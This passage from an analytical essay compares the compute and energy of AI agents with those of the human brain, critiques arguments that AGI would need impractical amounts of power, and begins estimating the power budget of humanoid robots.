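| 8,000 tokens | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s |
| 25,000 tokens | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 9 × 10¹² FLOP/s |
| 128,000 tokens | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 3.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s |

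The first two figures are below Carlsmith's range for the brain, and the third is about a twenty-sixth of his central estimate of 10¹⁵. All three cover only writing the output. For a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, reading the input takes over three times as much processor time as writing the answer.

Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, so the best models of late 2026 are well ahead of it. The companies that make those models don't publish their sizes. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, or 10¹¹ to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, not counting attention. Even a model with a trillion active parameters would need only 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to write 35 tokens per second, again not counting attention.

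### From FLOP/s to watts

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 10¹² FLOP per joule as a realistic efficiency for 2026, after allowing for real programs falling short of a chip's rating. At that efficiency, the three agents in the table would draw about 4.5, 9 and 38 watts.

These figures are probably too low, because memory usually limits how fast a model generates text. For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole context. Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token of context, or 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens.

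Epoch AI modelled both limits and calibrated the model against 111 test runs. The fit implied that chips achieve about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth. With those losses, a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips produces about 400,000 output tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input. Such a rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts:

- 120,000 watts ÷ 400,000 tokens per second = 0.3 joules per token
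- 0.3 joules × 35 tokens per second = about 10 watts for one agent

Longer inputs require much more power. With 25,000 tokens of input, the same hardware produces about a third as many output tokens, and the agent's share of the power rises to 35 watts. With 128,000 tokens, it produces a fortieth as many, and the share rises to about 420 watts.

The last figure assumes that the model processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch for every request. Agents mostly reread text they have already processed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85 percent of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, come from cached prompts. If the whole context is already cached, an agent writing 35 tokens per second has to read about 160 gigabytes per second from the cache. One rack has enough usable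 bandwidth for about 1,000 such agents, at 120 watts each. Using a small model to guess several tokens ahead for the large one to check can further reduce the power per agent.

An agent built on a model of this size therefore draws about 10 to 420 watts, compared with the brain's 20. Rack power includes the servers but not the building's cooling and power conversion, which Sharma estimates would add 20 to 50 percent.

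### Measured energy

Google published one of the few detailed measurements in August 2025. The median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, or about 860 joules:

| Part of the system | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready as spares | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 |

Google's estimate for the median prompt fell from 0.24 to 0.10 watt-hours when it counted only the chips actively working on prompts. Neither figure includes energy for training, the internet connection or the user's device. The median is also a poor guide to the energy use of long jobs, which can use hundreds of times as much as a typical prompt.

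In June 2025 Sam Altman said the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain what that figure covered. If the average ChatGPT message is 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, Altman's figure would work out to 0.3 joules per token.

A calculation for all of OpenAI gives a higher figure of about 1.5 joules per token. Epoch AI estimated that the company had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running its models and generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needed by the world's 15 million H100 equivalents at over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. At that rate, OpenAI would use 320 megawatts to generate those tokens. The range of 0.3 to 1.5 joules also includes the Kimi K2.6 estimates for inputs of 8,000 and 25,000 tokens.

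Newer tests measure agents instead of single prompts. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions of up to 200 turns to measure how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt, at a set speed. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips served many more agents per megawatt than the previous generation. This figure counts only the power used by the AI chips and their attached memory. In Google's breakdown, the chips use 58 percent of the energy, so a megawatt at the building's electricity meter might serve little more than half as many agents as the test result suggests.

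### One hour of work

GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a METR programming task that takes a person an hour, according to Epoch AI. At 0.3 to 1.5 joules per token, that is 8 to 420 watt-hours. The pseudonymous blogger caseymilkweed estimated in *Compute as People* that half an hour on one H100 replaces an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. At 670 watts, the H100 would use about 335 watt-hours in that time, which is near the top of the range.

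The estimate of the person's energy use varies much more, depending on what counts as energy used for the work. The table uses the earlier figures of 20 watts for the brain, 100 watts for the body and 80 megawatt-hours a year for the average American's total energy use.

| What counts as the person's energy | Watt-hours per hour of work | Model's energy as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Extra energy the brain uses to concentrate | under 1 | more than 8 to 420 |
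| Whole brain | 20 | 0.4 to 21 |
| Whole body | 100 | 0.08 to 4 |
| Whole body all year, divided by 2,000 working hours | 440 | 0.02 to 1 |
| American way of life during that hour | 9,100 | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| American way of life all year, divided by 2,000 working hours | 40,000 | 0.0002 to 0.01 |

Each row serves a different purpose. The second row is for comparing the brain and the computer as machines, and its results range from clearly favoring the model to clearly favoring the brain. A grid operator planning for more AI should use the first row. People still eat and heat their homes when a model takes over a task, so nearly all the electricity the model uses is additional.

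The comparison also assumes that the model succeeds. If it completes only half of its attempts, the energy per finished task doubles, and a person may have to spend time checking which attempts worked. On the other hand, these token counts come from a 2025 model, and the same programming task probably takes much less energy now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, though energy use won't have fallen exactly as fast.

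### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, proposed a single measure of what a model achieves with its power supply:

**intelligence per watt = share of questions answered correctly ÷ average power in watts**

"Intelligence per Watt" tested more than 20 models that can run on a laptop or workstation, using about a million chat and reasoning questions. It scored the models by dividing their success rate by the power they used, and this score rose 5.3-fold in two years. The power in the fourth column is the success rate divided by the score.

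| Year | Model and chip | Correct | Implied power | Intelligence per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on a Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 290 W | 0.0008 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on an RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 270 W | 0.0018 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 170 W | 0.0042 |

Better answers account for a factor of 3.1, and lower power for the remaining factor of 1.7. The measure doesn't include how long an answer takes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also calculated accuracy per joule, which includes time. By that measure, the gain was 18-fold because the newer systems were also faster.

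Because the score leaves out time, a system can score higher even if it uses more energy per question. Someone who got 71.3 percent of the questions right with a 20-watt brain would score 0.036, more than eight times as high as the M4 Max. But if the person took ten minutes per question and the computer took 30 seconds, the brain would use 12,000 joules per question and the computer's chip 5,100.

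Dividing by power can also favour a useless system. A 2-watt chip that got 1 percent of the questions right would score 0.005 and beat the M4 Max. Together, 85 such chips would use as much power as the M4 Max, but connecting them wouldn't produce a system that gets 71 percent right.

The study also has practical limits. The researchers measured only the accelerator's power, not the rest of the computer's. Most of the questions needed a single reply, whereas much human work involves many steps. The researchers also ran one question at a time on both local and data-centre chips, which leaves out a data centre's main advantage, that it can process many questions together. In their tests, processing 64 questions together gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as processing them singly.

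### Hard results take many agents

A system meant to match people at everything would have to do harder work than an hour-long programming task. Two projects from 2026 give a rough idea of the resources such work takes.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. OpenAI hasn't published the agents' size or power use. If each was like the Kimi K2.6 agent with a long cached context, at 120 watts and 3.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, the totals would be:

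- power: 10,000 × 120 watts = 1.2 megawatts
- energy: 1.2 megawatts × 88 hours = 106 megawatt-hours
- computation: 10,000 × 3.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s × 317,000 seconds = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The computing rate, 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is above the top of Carlsmith's range for a brain, but no single person had solved the problem. The total computation is about a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. People may also have done some of the thinking. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

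The second project was an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

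The price allows a rough estimate of the energy used. At an assumed $2.50 an hour per chip, $100,000 would rent 670 H100s for 60 hours. At 670 watts each, they would use about 27 megawatt-hours, which costs $2,700 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The actual energy use is probably lower, since Anthropic's price has to cover more than chips.

### How many workers the chips could run

Dividing the world's computing power by the amount needed to match one worker gives the number of human-equivalent systems it could run. The result depends mostly on the choice of unit.

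Epoch AI did the calculation in several ways for OpenAI in 2025. The company could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day to run its models. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that is enough for only about 100,000 workers. Counting tokens gives far more. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's 19 trillion daily tokens match the thinking of 80 million people. Using the 100,000 to a million tokens that GPT-5 needs for an hour-long task gives 2.4 to 24 million workers instead. Epoch AI combined the two token methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent range of 400,000 to 300 million. (It describes this as around 500 times the brain-based count, but its own figures give a factor of 70.)

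The count covers only tasks that the models could already do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. The brain-based count, by contrast, estimates how many whole brains the chips could match, though nobody has the software to run one.

Sharma estimated the world's total AI computing power from electricity use. Data centres averaged about 47 gigawatts in 2024. If AI used 5 to 30 percent of that, the total after cooling losses, at 10¹² FLOP per joule, was 1.8 to 11 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That equals 180,000 to 1.1 million brains at Sharma's figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, or ten times as many at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵.

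Chips sold since then could run many more agents. The GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 make up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that, running Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion tokens per second with short inputs, or 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. At 35 tokens per second for each agent, that is enough for 14 million to 570 million agents. An agent running nonstop writes about 3 million tokens a day, which matches the daily thinking of 13 people if thought is counted in tokens. Based on the token counts from METR's tasks, however, the agent is equivalent to 0.4 to 4 workers.

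A later paper, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), projects how many AI agents could run at once. It uses expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models, or billions on cheaper ones. Slow data centre construction could delay reaching these numbers.

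These estimates also depend on how well the hardware performs in practice. Epoch AI's index of agent capacity assumes a context of 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens per request. In one check with a newer model, Kimi K3, a GB300 ran at only about half the predicted speed, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

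*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts systems with several traits that might make people think they deserve moral consideration, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn. These "digital minds" don't have to match a person's abilities. Shiller forecasts 4.8 million of them in 2030 by adding up likely uses, such as virtual friends and assistants. A second method gives 44 million, assuming that one ten-thousandth of the world's AI computing power goes to digital minds, measured against a small language model with 7 billion parameters.

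The choice of unit can easily outweigh everything else in such a forecast. In one of Shiller's illustrations, the world has 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s in 2050 and devotes 0.1 percent of it to digital minds:

| FLOP/s for one mind | Number of minds |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸, as in Shiller's illustration | 20,000 |
| 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain | 20 million |
| 3.8 × 10¹³, the long-context agent above | about 500 million |

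Shiller expects demand to limit the number of digital minds before computing power does. For AI work in general, computing power may be the first limit in the short run. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them at a fixed model size was growing only 3.4-fold a year.

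## The argument that AGI would need too much energy

AI agents now do expert work on tens or hundreds of watts. That is hard to square with a claim that scientists and forecasters have made for years: that a machine with human abilities would need more electricity than anyone could supply. Their versions differ, but they all rest on four premises:

1. The human brain performs *N* operations a second.
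2. A machine with the same abilities must perform at least as many.
3. Computer chips use *E* joules for each operation.
4. *N* × *E* is more power than anyone can practically supply.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. The result depends mostly on *N*. The table assumes 10¹² operations per joule and electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The last column shows how many such systems could run on 30 gigawatts, the total capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

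| Required FLOP/s | Power for one system | Electricity per hour | Systems that 30 GW could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 W | 0.1 cents | 3 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 kW | 10 cents | 30 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 kW | $10 | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁹ | 10 MW | $1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10²¹ | 1 GW | $100,000 | 30 |

Carlsmith's favoured range for the brain covers only the first three rows. People who think energy rules out AGI usually start from the estimate in the bottom row or a higher one.

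The efficiency figure is about right for new hardware. One Rubin GPU draws roughly 1.8 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. NVIDIA rates it at 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, which works out to 2.2 × 10¹² operations per joule. Including the power used by the rest of the data centre lowers that to 1.6 × 10¹², and a program that reaches about 60 percent of the GPU's peak speed gets 10¹² operations per joule.

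Older chips are less efficient. The 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 powered about 15 million H100 equivalents, so each needed about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and everything else on the site. That is 5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule at peak. At 40 percent utilization it falls to 2 × 10¹¹, which would multiply every power figure in the table by five. This correction is significant, but it is much smaller than the spread in the table's operation counts, which differ by a factor of 100 million.

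### Ten terawatts for one mind

In *What, Me Worry?*, the theoretical physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) used a short version of the argument to explain why he wasn't very concerned about AI. He estimated that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts (10¹³ watts), within a factor of two of all the power humanity used. The brain uses about 10 watts, so computers would have to become 10¹² times more efficient to match it. That would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

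Krauss didn't say how many operations a second he had in mind, so Sandberg worked backwards from the 10 terawatts. By his estimate, the world's computers then used 25 nanojoules per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. He assumed one nanojoule for a GPU, which raises the figure to 10²². The Titan X, one of the better GPUs of the time, used only 0.04 nanojoules, which would imply 2.5 × 10²³. That is more than 30 times the number of bits a 20-watt brain could erase each second at the Landauer limit.

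Sandberg also pointed out that GPUs could already transcribe speech fairly well. If the brain performs 10²² operations a second, a GPU running at 10¹¹ has a hundred-billionth of the brain's computing power. Recognising speech may be a small part of what the brain does, but it surely takes up more than a hundred-billionth of that power.

The 120-year estimate also depends on how fast energy efficiency improves. Sandberg objected that the energy per operation had halved every 1.57 years, which would cut the wait to 63 years. Krauss's assumed rate was closer to the actual rate after 2000, when the halving time was about 2.7 years.

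But the machine doesn't have to run on 10 watts, because a data centre can supply a gigawatt. Getting from 10 terawatts to one gigawatt takes 13 doublings in energy efficiency, or 40 years at Krauss's rate. If the requirement is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a machine already needs only a kilowatt, and reaching Krauss's 10 watts would take seven more doublings, or about 20 years.

Krauss concluded from his numbers only that thinking computers would need a very different architecture. He said he could imagine no other obstacle in principle.

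### The Erasi equation

A more detailed version comes from two neuroscientists. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimated the power that a machine would need to outthink humanity. They call their formula the Erasi equation, for "energy requirement for artificial superintelligence":

**power = power of one brain × *f* × *G* × *s***

Here *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, *G* is the number of people the machine has to outthink, and *s* is the margin by which it must outthink them.

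For *f*, they used the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. One simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. Scaling up to a human brain takes two steps:

- 10,000 times as many neurons: 270 kW × 10⁴ = 2.7 gigawatts
- 30,000 times the speed, to keep up with real time: 2.7 GW × 3 × 10⁴ = 8 × 10¹³ watts

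Dividing the speed-corrected power by Stiefel and Coggan's figure of 12 watts for the brain gives an *f* of about 7 × 10¹², but they use 2.7 × 10¹³, about four times as much. Their figure for the gap before the speed correction, 9 × 10⁸, is also four times the 2.25 × 10⁸ that results from dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts.

They set *s* at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The results are:

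- to outthink one person: 12 × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 1 × 3 = 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts
- to outthink eight billion people: 12 × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 = 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts

American power stations can generate about 1.2 × 10¹² watts. The larger result is about 2 percent of everything the Sun emits.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. A preprint by the same authors, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, compared the machine with only the eight million people they thought were planning and coordinating society at any time. They also said the simulation ran 300,000 times slower than a real brain, compared with 30,000 in the published paper. The preprint's high estimate was 7.8 × 10²² watts, a hundred times lower than the published paper's. Its low estimate was 10¹³ watts, because they allowed a thousandfold saving for a machine that didn't copy the brain's exact biology. The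 published paper mentions this saving but doesn't include it in its low estimate.

The argument's main weakness is its choice of simulation. At the speed Stiefel and Coggan report, the Blue Brain simulation uses about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s for each neuron it simulates in real time. The leaky memory neuron described earlier needs about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, or about 1/250,000 as much. Blue Brain's researchers had good reason to compute the extra detail, because they wanted to study the biology. But the energy their simulation uses is a poor guide to the energy needed to do what the neuron does.

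The computer was also inefficient. It performed about 5 × 10⁹ operations per joule, while Frontier, a supercomputer that Stiefel and Coggan cite in the same paper, performs 8 × 10¹⁰.

They accept that a machine needn't copy the brain, but argue that it would have to do the same amount of computation, just as an ox and a car must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. They reject the idea that clever programming could reduce that amount, and don't accept success in limited areas such as writing text as evidence of human-like intelligence.

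The analogy between thinking and pulling a cart assumes that thinking requires some minimum amount of work, which is what the argument needs to show. Physicists can use a cart's load and the friction of its wheels to calculate the work needed to pull it. Nobody knows a comparable minimum for thinking, and for simpler problems the amount of computation depends heavily on the method. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, while a good sorting program produces the same list with about 2 × 10⁷.

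The Erasi equation gives a much lower power if the computing requirement is lower. If matching one brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the machine draws a kilowatt and *f* is about 80. Outthinking one person by a factor of three then takes 3 kilowatts, but outthinking all eight billion people still takes 24 terawatts, about seven times the world's average electricity use. The argument about outthinking humanity therefore still holds, but only for a machine that does the equivalent of everyone's thinking at once. A system could surpass humanity at science without matching the computation that eight billion brains use for seeing, walking and making everyday decisions.

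### One step in a 0.4 percent forecast

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made energy part of a longer argument. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, who had studied possible successors to the transistor, worked at OpenAI. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below human cost, which they took to be $25 an hour. They thought AGI was likely to arrive eventually.

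"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten things that must happen by then for transformative AGI to exist, such as inventing the algorithms, building cheap robots and avoiding wars. It gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies them to get 0.4 percent. Two of the ten concern computing and power: getting the running cost below $25 an hour (16 percent), and producing enough chips and electricity (46 percent).

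They estimated the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, starting from the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith and Cotra both used. They added three orders of magnitude because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, and two more because a neuron keeps computing when it isn't firing. A 10²¹ FLOP/s system would need a million H100s, and they allowed 1.4 kilowatts for each, including cooling and other equipment. At seven cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour. Running 100 million such systems would take 10¹⁷ watts, about as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even free fusion power wouldn't help, because the waste heat would make the planet unlivable.

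Both additions to the brain estimate look doubtful now. The first relied on the seven-layer network described earlier, which turned out to be far larger than necessary. The second was based on the assumption that Carlsmith had ignored the computation between spikes, but he had estimated it separately.

Their cost forecast doesn't assume that AGI needs as much computing power as the brain, however. They spread their probability evenly over ten requirements, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less to 10²⁵ or more. They then gave a 98 percent chance that computation would become at least ten times cheaper, 48 percent for a hundred times, 8 percent for a thousand times and 2 percent for ten thousand times. Combining these shows what their 16 percent consists of:

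| Requirement | Cost per hour in 2023 | Chance of falling below $25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $25 | 98% |
| 10¹⁷ | $250 | 48% |
| 10¹⁸ | $2,500 | 8% |
| 10¹⁹ | $25,000 | 2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | $250,000 or more | about 0 |

(A tenfold saving would bring the 10¹⁷ system only to the threshold, and they don't count that as success.)

Each requirement has a 10 percent probability, so the total is a tenth of the last column's sum, or about 16 percent. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the first row. Someone confident that AGI needs no more than 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would raise this step's probability from 16 percent to about 98 percent without changing anything else. At Carlsmith's central 10¹⁵, the system would have cost $2.50 an hour when they wrote.

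Their hardware forecast was also somewhat low. They extrapolated growth of 27 percent a year in operations per dollar, or about 38 times in 15 years. Epoch AI has since measured growth of 49 percent a year, which would come to about 400 times over 15 years if it continued.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognized that the important assumption was how much computing power AGI needs. They were more than 99 percent sure that if human-cost AGI arrives by 2043, the reason will be that it needs far less computing power than the brain. They thought miraculous new transistors or cheap energy were much less likely explanations.

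Energy and computing costs aren't the main reason their forecast is so low. Even if both of those steps were certain, the other eight together would still give a probability of only about 5 percent.

### What the brain's 20 watts prove

In his reply to Krauss, Sandberg argues that the brain's energy use proves only that a system this efficient can exist. Engineered systems could do the same mental work with much more energy or much less. He writes that assuming a number of operations per second for the brain and then calculating the energy needed "will give you any answer you want". In an earlier post, he had used 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP/s to be on the safe side. Others have argued that what matters is conscious thought, which may handle only about 40 bits a second.

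He gives several reasons why a machine might need less. A simpler model of each neuron can save a factor of a hundred, and specialised hardware another ten to a hundred. How directly a system does a task matters even more. A computer can add a thousand numbers in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour, because human arithmetic runs on top of a mind built for other things. Computers can also directly perform some operations that neurons can at best approximate, such as inverting a large matrix.

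Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a similar point with a call-centre worker, whose brain has to keep its visual cortex, sense of smell and athletic reflexes running while she talks on the phone. An AI answering the same calls could do without them. But they also say the first AGI might be much less efficient than the brain, because early machines are often much less efficient than evolved systems, and engineers still struggle to match muscles or photosynthesis.

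Adding numbers is an easy example for Sandberg because brains are unusually bad at it. His examples removed an argument against AGI by showing that some mental tasks can be done with fewer operations than the brain uses. But in 2016 they couldn't show how much computation human-level reasoning would take, so they weren't an argument that AGI was feasible.

Some engineers outside the debate about AGI also use the brain's computing power as a requirement. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) estimated that a spacecraft with the brain's computing power would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons between 2050 and 2060. This estimate would be a poor guide to how heavy a probe had to be if the probe could reason well with a thousandth of that computing power.

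### Watts per mind or cost per task

Comparing a machine's watts with a brain's also leaves out how long the machine takes. Someone paying for work cares about the energy for each finished task:

**energy per finished task = power × time per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed**

Suppose an AI system draws 100 kilowatts, 5,000 times as much as a brain. If it attempts a task that takes a person an hour, spends one minute on each attempt and succeeds half the time, it would need two minutes on average to finish the task. It would use 3.3 kilowatt-hours, about 170 times what a brain uses in an hour, and the electricity would cost 33 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting 100 H100s for two minutes at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $8. An employer who pays someone $25 an hour for the same work would save money by using the system, even though it is far less energy-efficient than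 the employee.

Chips cost much more than electricity in this example, so price limits the use of such a system well before energy does. Even an agent that uses only 100 watts might cost more per finished task than a person does if it needs constant checking or fails nine times out of ten.

Total electricity demand can rise even as each task uses less energy. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the power used per AI task is falling faster than efficiency has improved for any other use of energy on record. Data centres' total electricity demand still rose 17 percent in 2025, because more people used AI and used it for more demanding work.

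### The premises in 2026

The best evidence about the premises now comes from AI systems. The long-context agent described earlier runs at about 3.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If the brain performs 10²¹ operations a second, an agent of that size does hour-long programming tasks with less than a twenty-millionth of the brain's computing power. Either the brain performs far fewer operations, or machines don't need to match its computing power.

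If each of the 10,000 agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had needed 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the low end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for the brain, the project would have needed 10²⁴ FLOP/s. All the AI chips in the world add up to about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s at peak, so OpenAI could not have run the project.

A defender of the argument can reply that these agents aren't AGI because they can't yet do everything a person can, and that the missing abilities might need far more computation. Nothing measured so far rules that out. But the defender can no longer rely on a general rule that machines must compute as much as brains. They have to say which abilities are missing and why those would take millions of times as much computation as programming or proving theorems.

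The argument is roughly correct that chips use about a trillionth of a joule per operation, and the brain is more efficient if it performs anything like 10¹⁵ useful operations a second on 20 watts. Critics such as Stiefel and Coggan are right that this is a serious engineering gap, but chips would need an impossible amount of power only if human-level AI required an extremely high number of operations per second.

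The largest data centre could now run even the system in the bottom row of the table. According to the Epoch AI figures given earlier, a mind that needed 10²¹ FLOP/s would use most of that data centre's capacity, which would be extremely expensive.

### Impossible, too expensive or short of power

People who argue that AGI would need too much energy often switch between three conclusions that need very different evidence. The strongest is that AGI is impossible. No one cited above claims this. Stiefel and Coggan say that superintelligence isn't impossible in principle, and suggest building it from organic molecules or other brain-like materials. Showing that existing chips could never support AGI would require knowing the minimum computation that any possible design needs, and nobody has found such a minimum.

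A weaker conclusion is that AGI could exist but would be too expensive to compete with people. Whether that is true depends on wages and on how much computing power AGI needs. At the 2023 price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, $25 rented about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for an hour. If the computing power that a dollar buys grew by 49 percent a year, $25 would rent about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s three years later. A system that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would then cost less than $1 an hour, while one that needed 10¹⁹ would cost hundreds of times as much as a person paid $25 an hour. At the same growth rate, a system that cost ten times too much would become competitive in about six years, so high costs would usually delay competition with people rather than prevent it.

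The best-supported claim is that electricity will limit how many AGI systems can run at once. The world uses about 28,200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. That averages 3.2 terawatts. Running a one-kilowatt system around the clock for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take 3.5 terawatts. Each system could work more than four times as many hours as a person, so fewer systems might be enough, but they would still use a large share of the world's electricity.

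Data centres will have far less power than that in the near future. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that their consumption will roughly double from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. The 2030 figure is equivalent to an average of 108 gigawatts. Half of that could run about 54 million AGI systems at once if each drew 1 kilowatt, or 540,000 if each drew 100 kilowatts. More efficient chips would raise both numbers.

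Much of the difficulty is in building and connecting equipment. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging among the bottlenecks. In Britain, developers have proposed 140 data centres that could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. OpenAI's Stargate project is due to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026.

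These limits may be less strict than they seem. Researchers at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people thought. Companies can also spread work across regions when a local grid has no spare capacity. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Many separate AGI systems would be easier to spread out than a training run, because they would need to exchange far less data.

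## How much power a robot can spare for computing

Unlike a data centre, a robot that carries its own computer has to run it from a battery, and the same battery has to move the robot. Storing more energy makes the battery heavier, and the motors then spend some of the extra energy carrying it. The robot also has to get rid of its heat through a body about the size of a person's. Its average power budget follows from how long it has to run:

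**average power in watts = battery energy in watt-hours ÷ running time in hours**

People face the same constraint, but body fat stores much more energy per kilogram than a battery. An adult at rest uses 100 watts, 20 of them in the brain, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Fat stores roughly 9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so about 270 grams would supply a day's energy. A good lithium-ion cell stores about 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so the same energy would take nearly 10 kilograms of cells.

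The difference in useful work is smaller, because muscles turn only about a quarter of their fuel into movement, while electric motors convert most of their electricity. Robots may lose some of that advantage by moving less economically. *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) simulated a humanoid copying a person's movements and found that human muscles were on average 3.3 times as efficient as the robot's motors. The simulations ignored contact with the ground, so they are a poor guide to walking.

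### The budget of one humanoid

In June 2026, NVIDIA announced a reference humanoid for researchers, a standard design that laboratories can buy and build on. It combines a body made by the Chinese company Unitree, nearly six feet tall and weighing 150 pounds (68 kilograms), with NVIDIA's robot computer, Jetson Thor. The battery holds 0.972 kilowatt-hours and lasts about three hours:

972 watt-hours ÷ 3 hours = 324 watts

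Thor draws 40 to 130 watts, depending on its settings. NVIDIA doesn't say how hard the computer or the motors work during the three hours. If the computer draws the full 130 watts, it takes 40 percent of the power budget and leaves 194 watts for everything else. The brain takes half that share of a resting body's energy.

If the robot needed a 1-kilowatt computer instead, the total would rise to 1,194 watts and the battery would last 49 minutes. The table keeps the other 194 watts fixed and uses the round figure of 10¹² operations per joule.

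| Computer's power | Computing speed | Whole robot | Running time |
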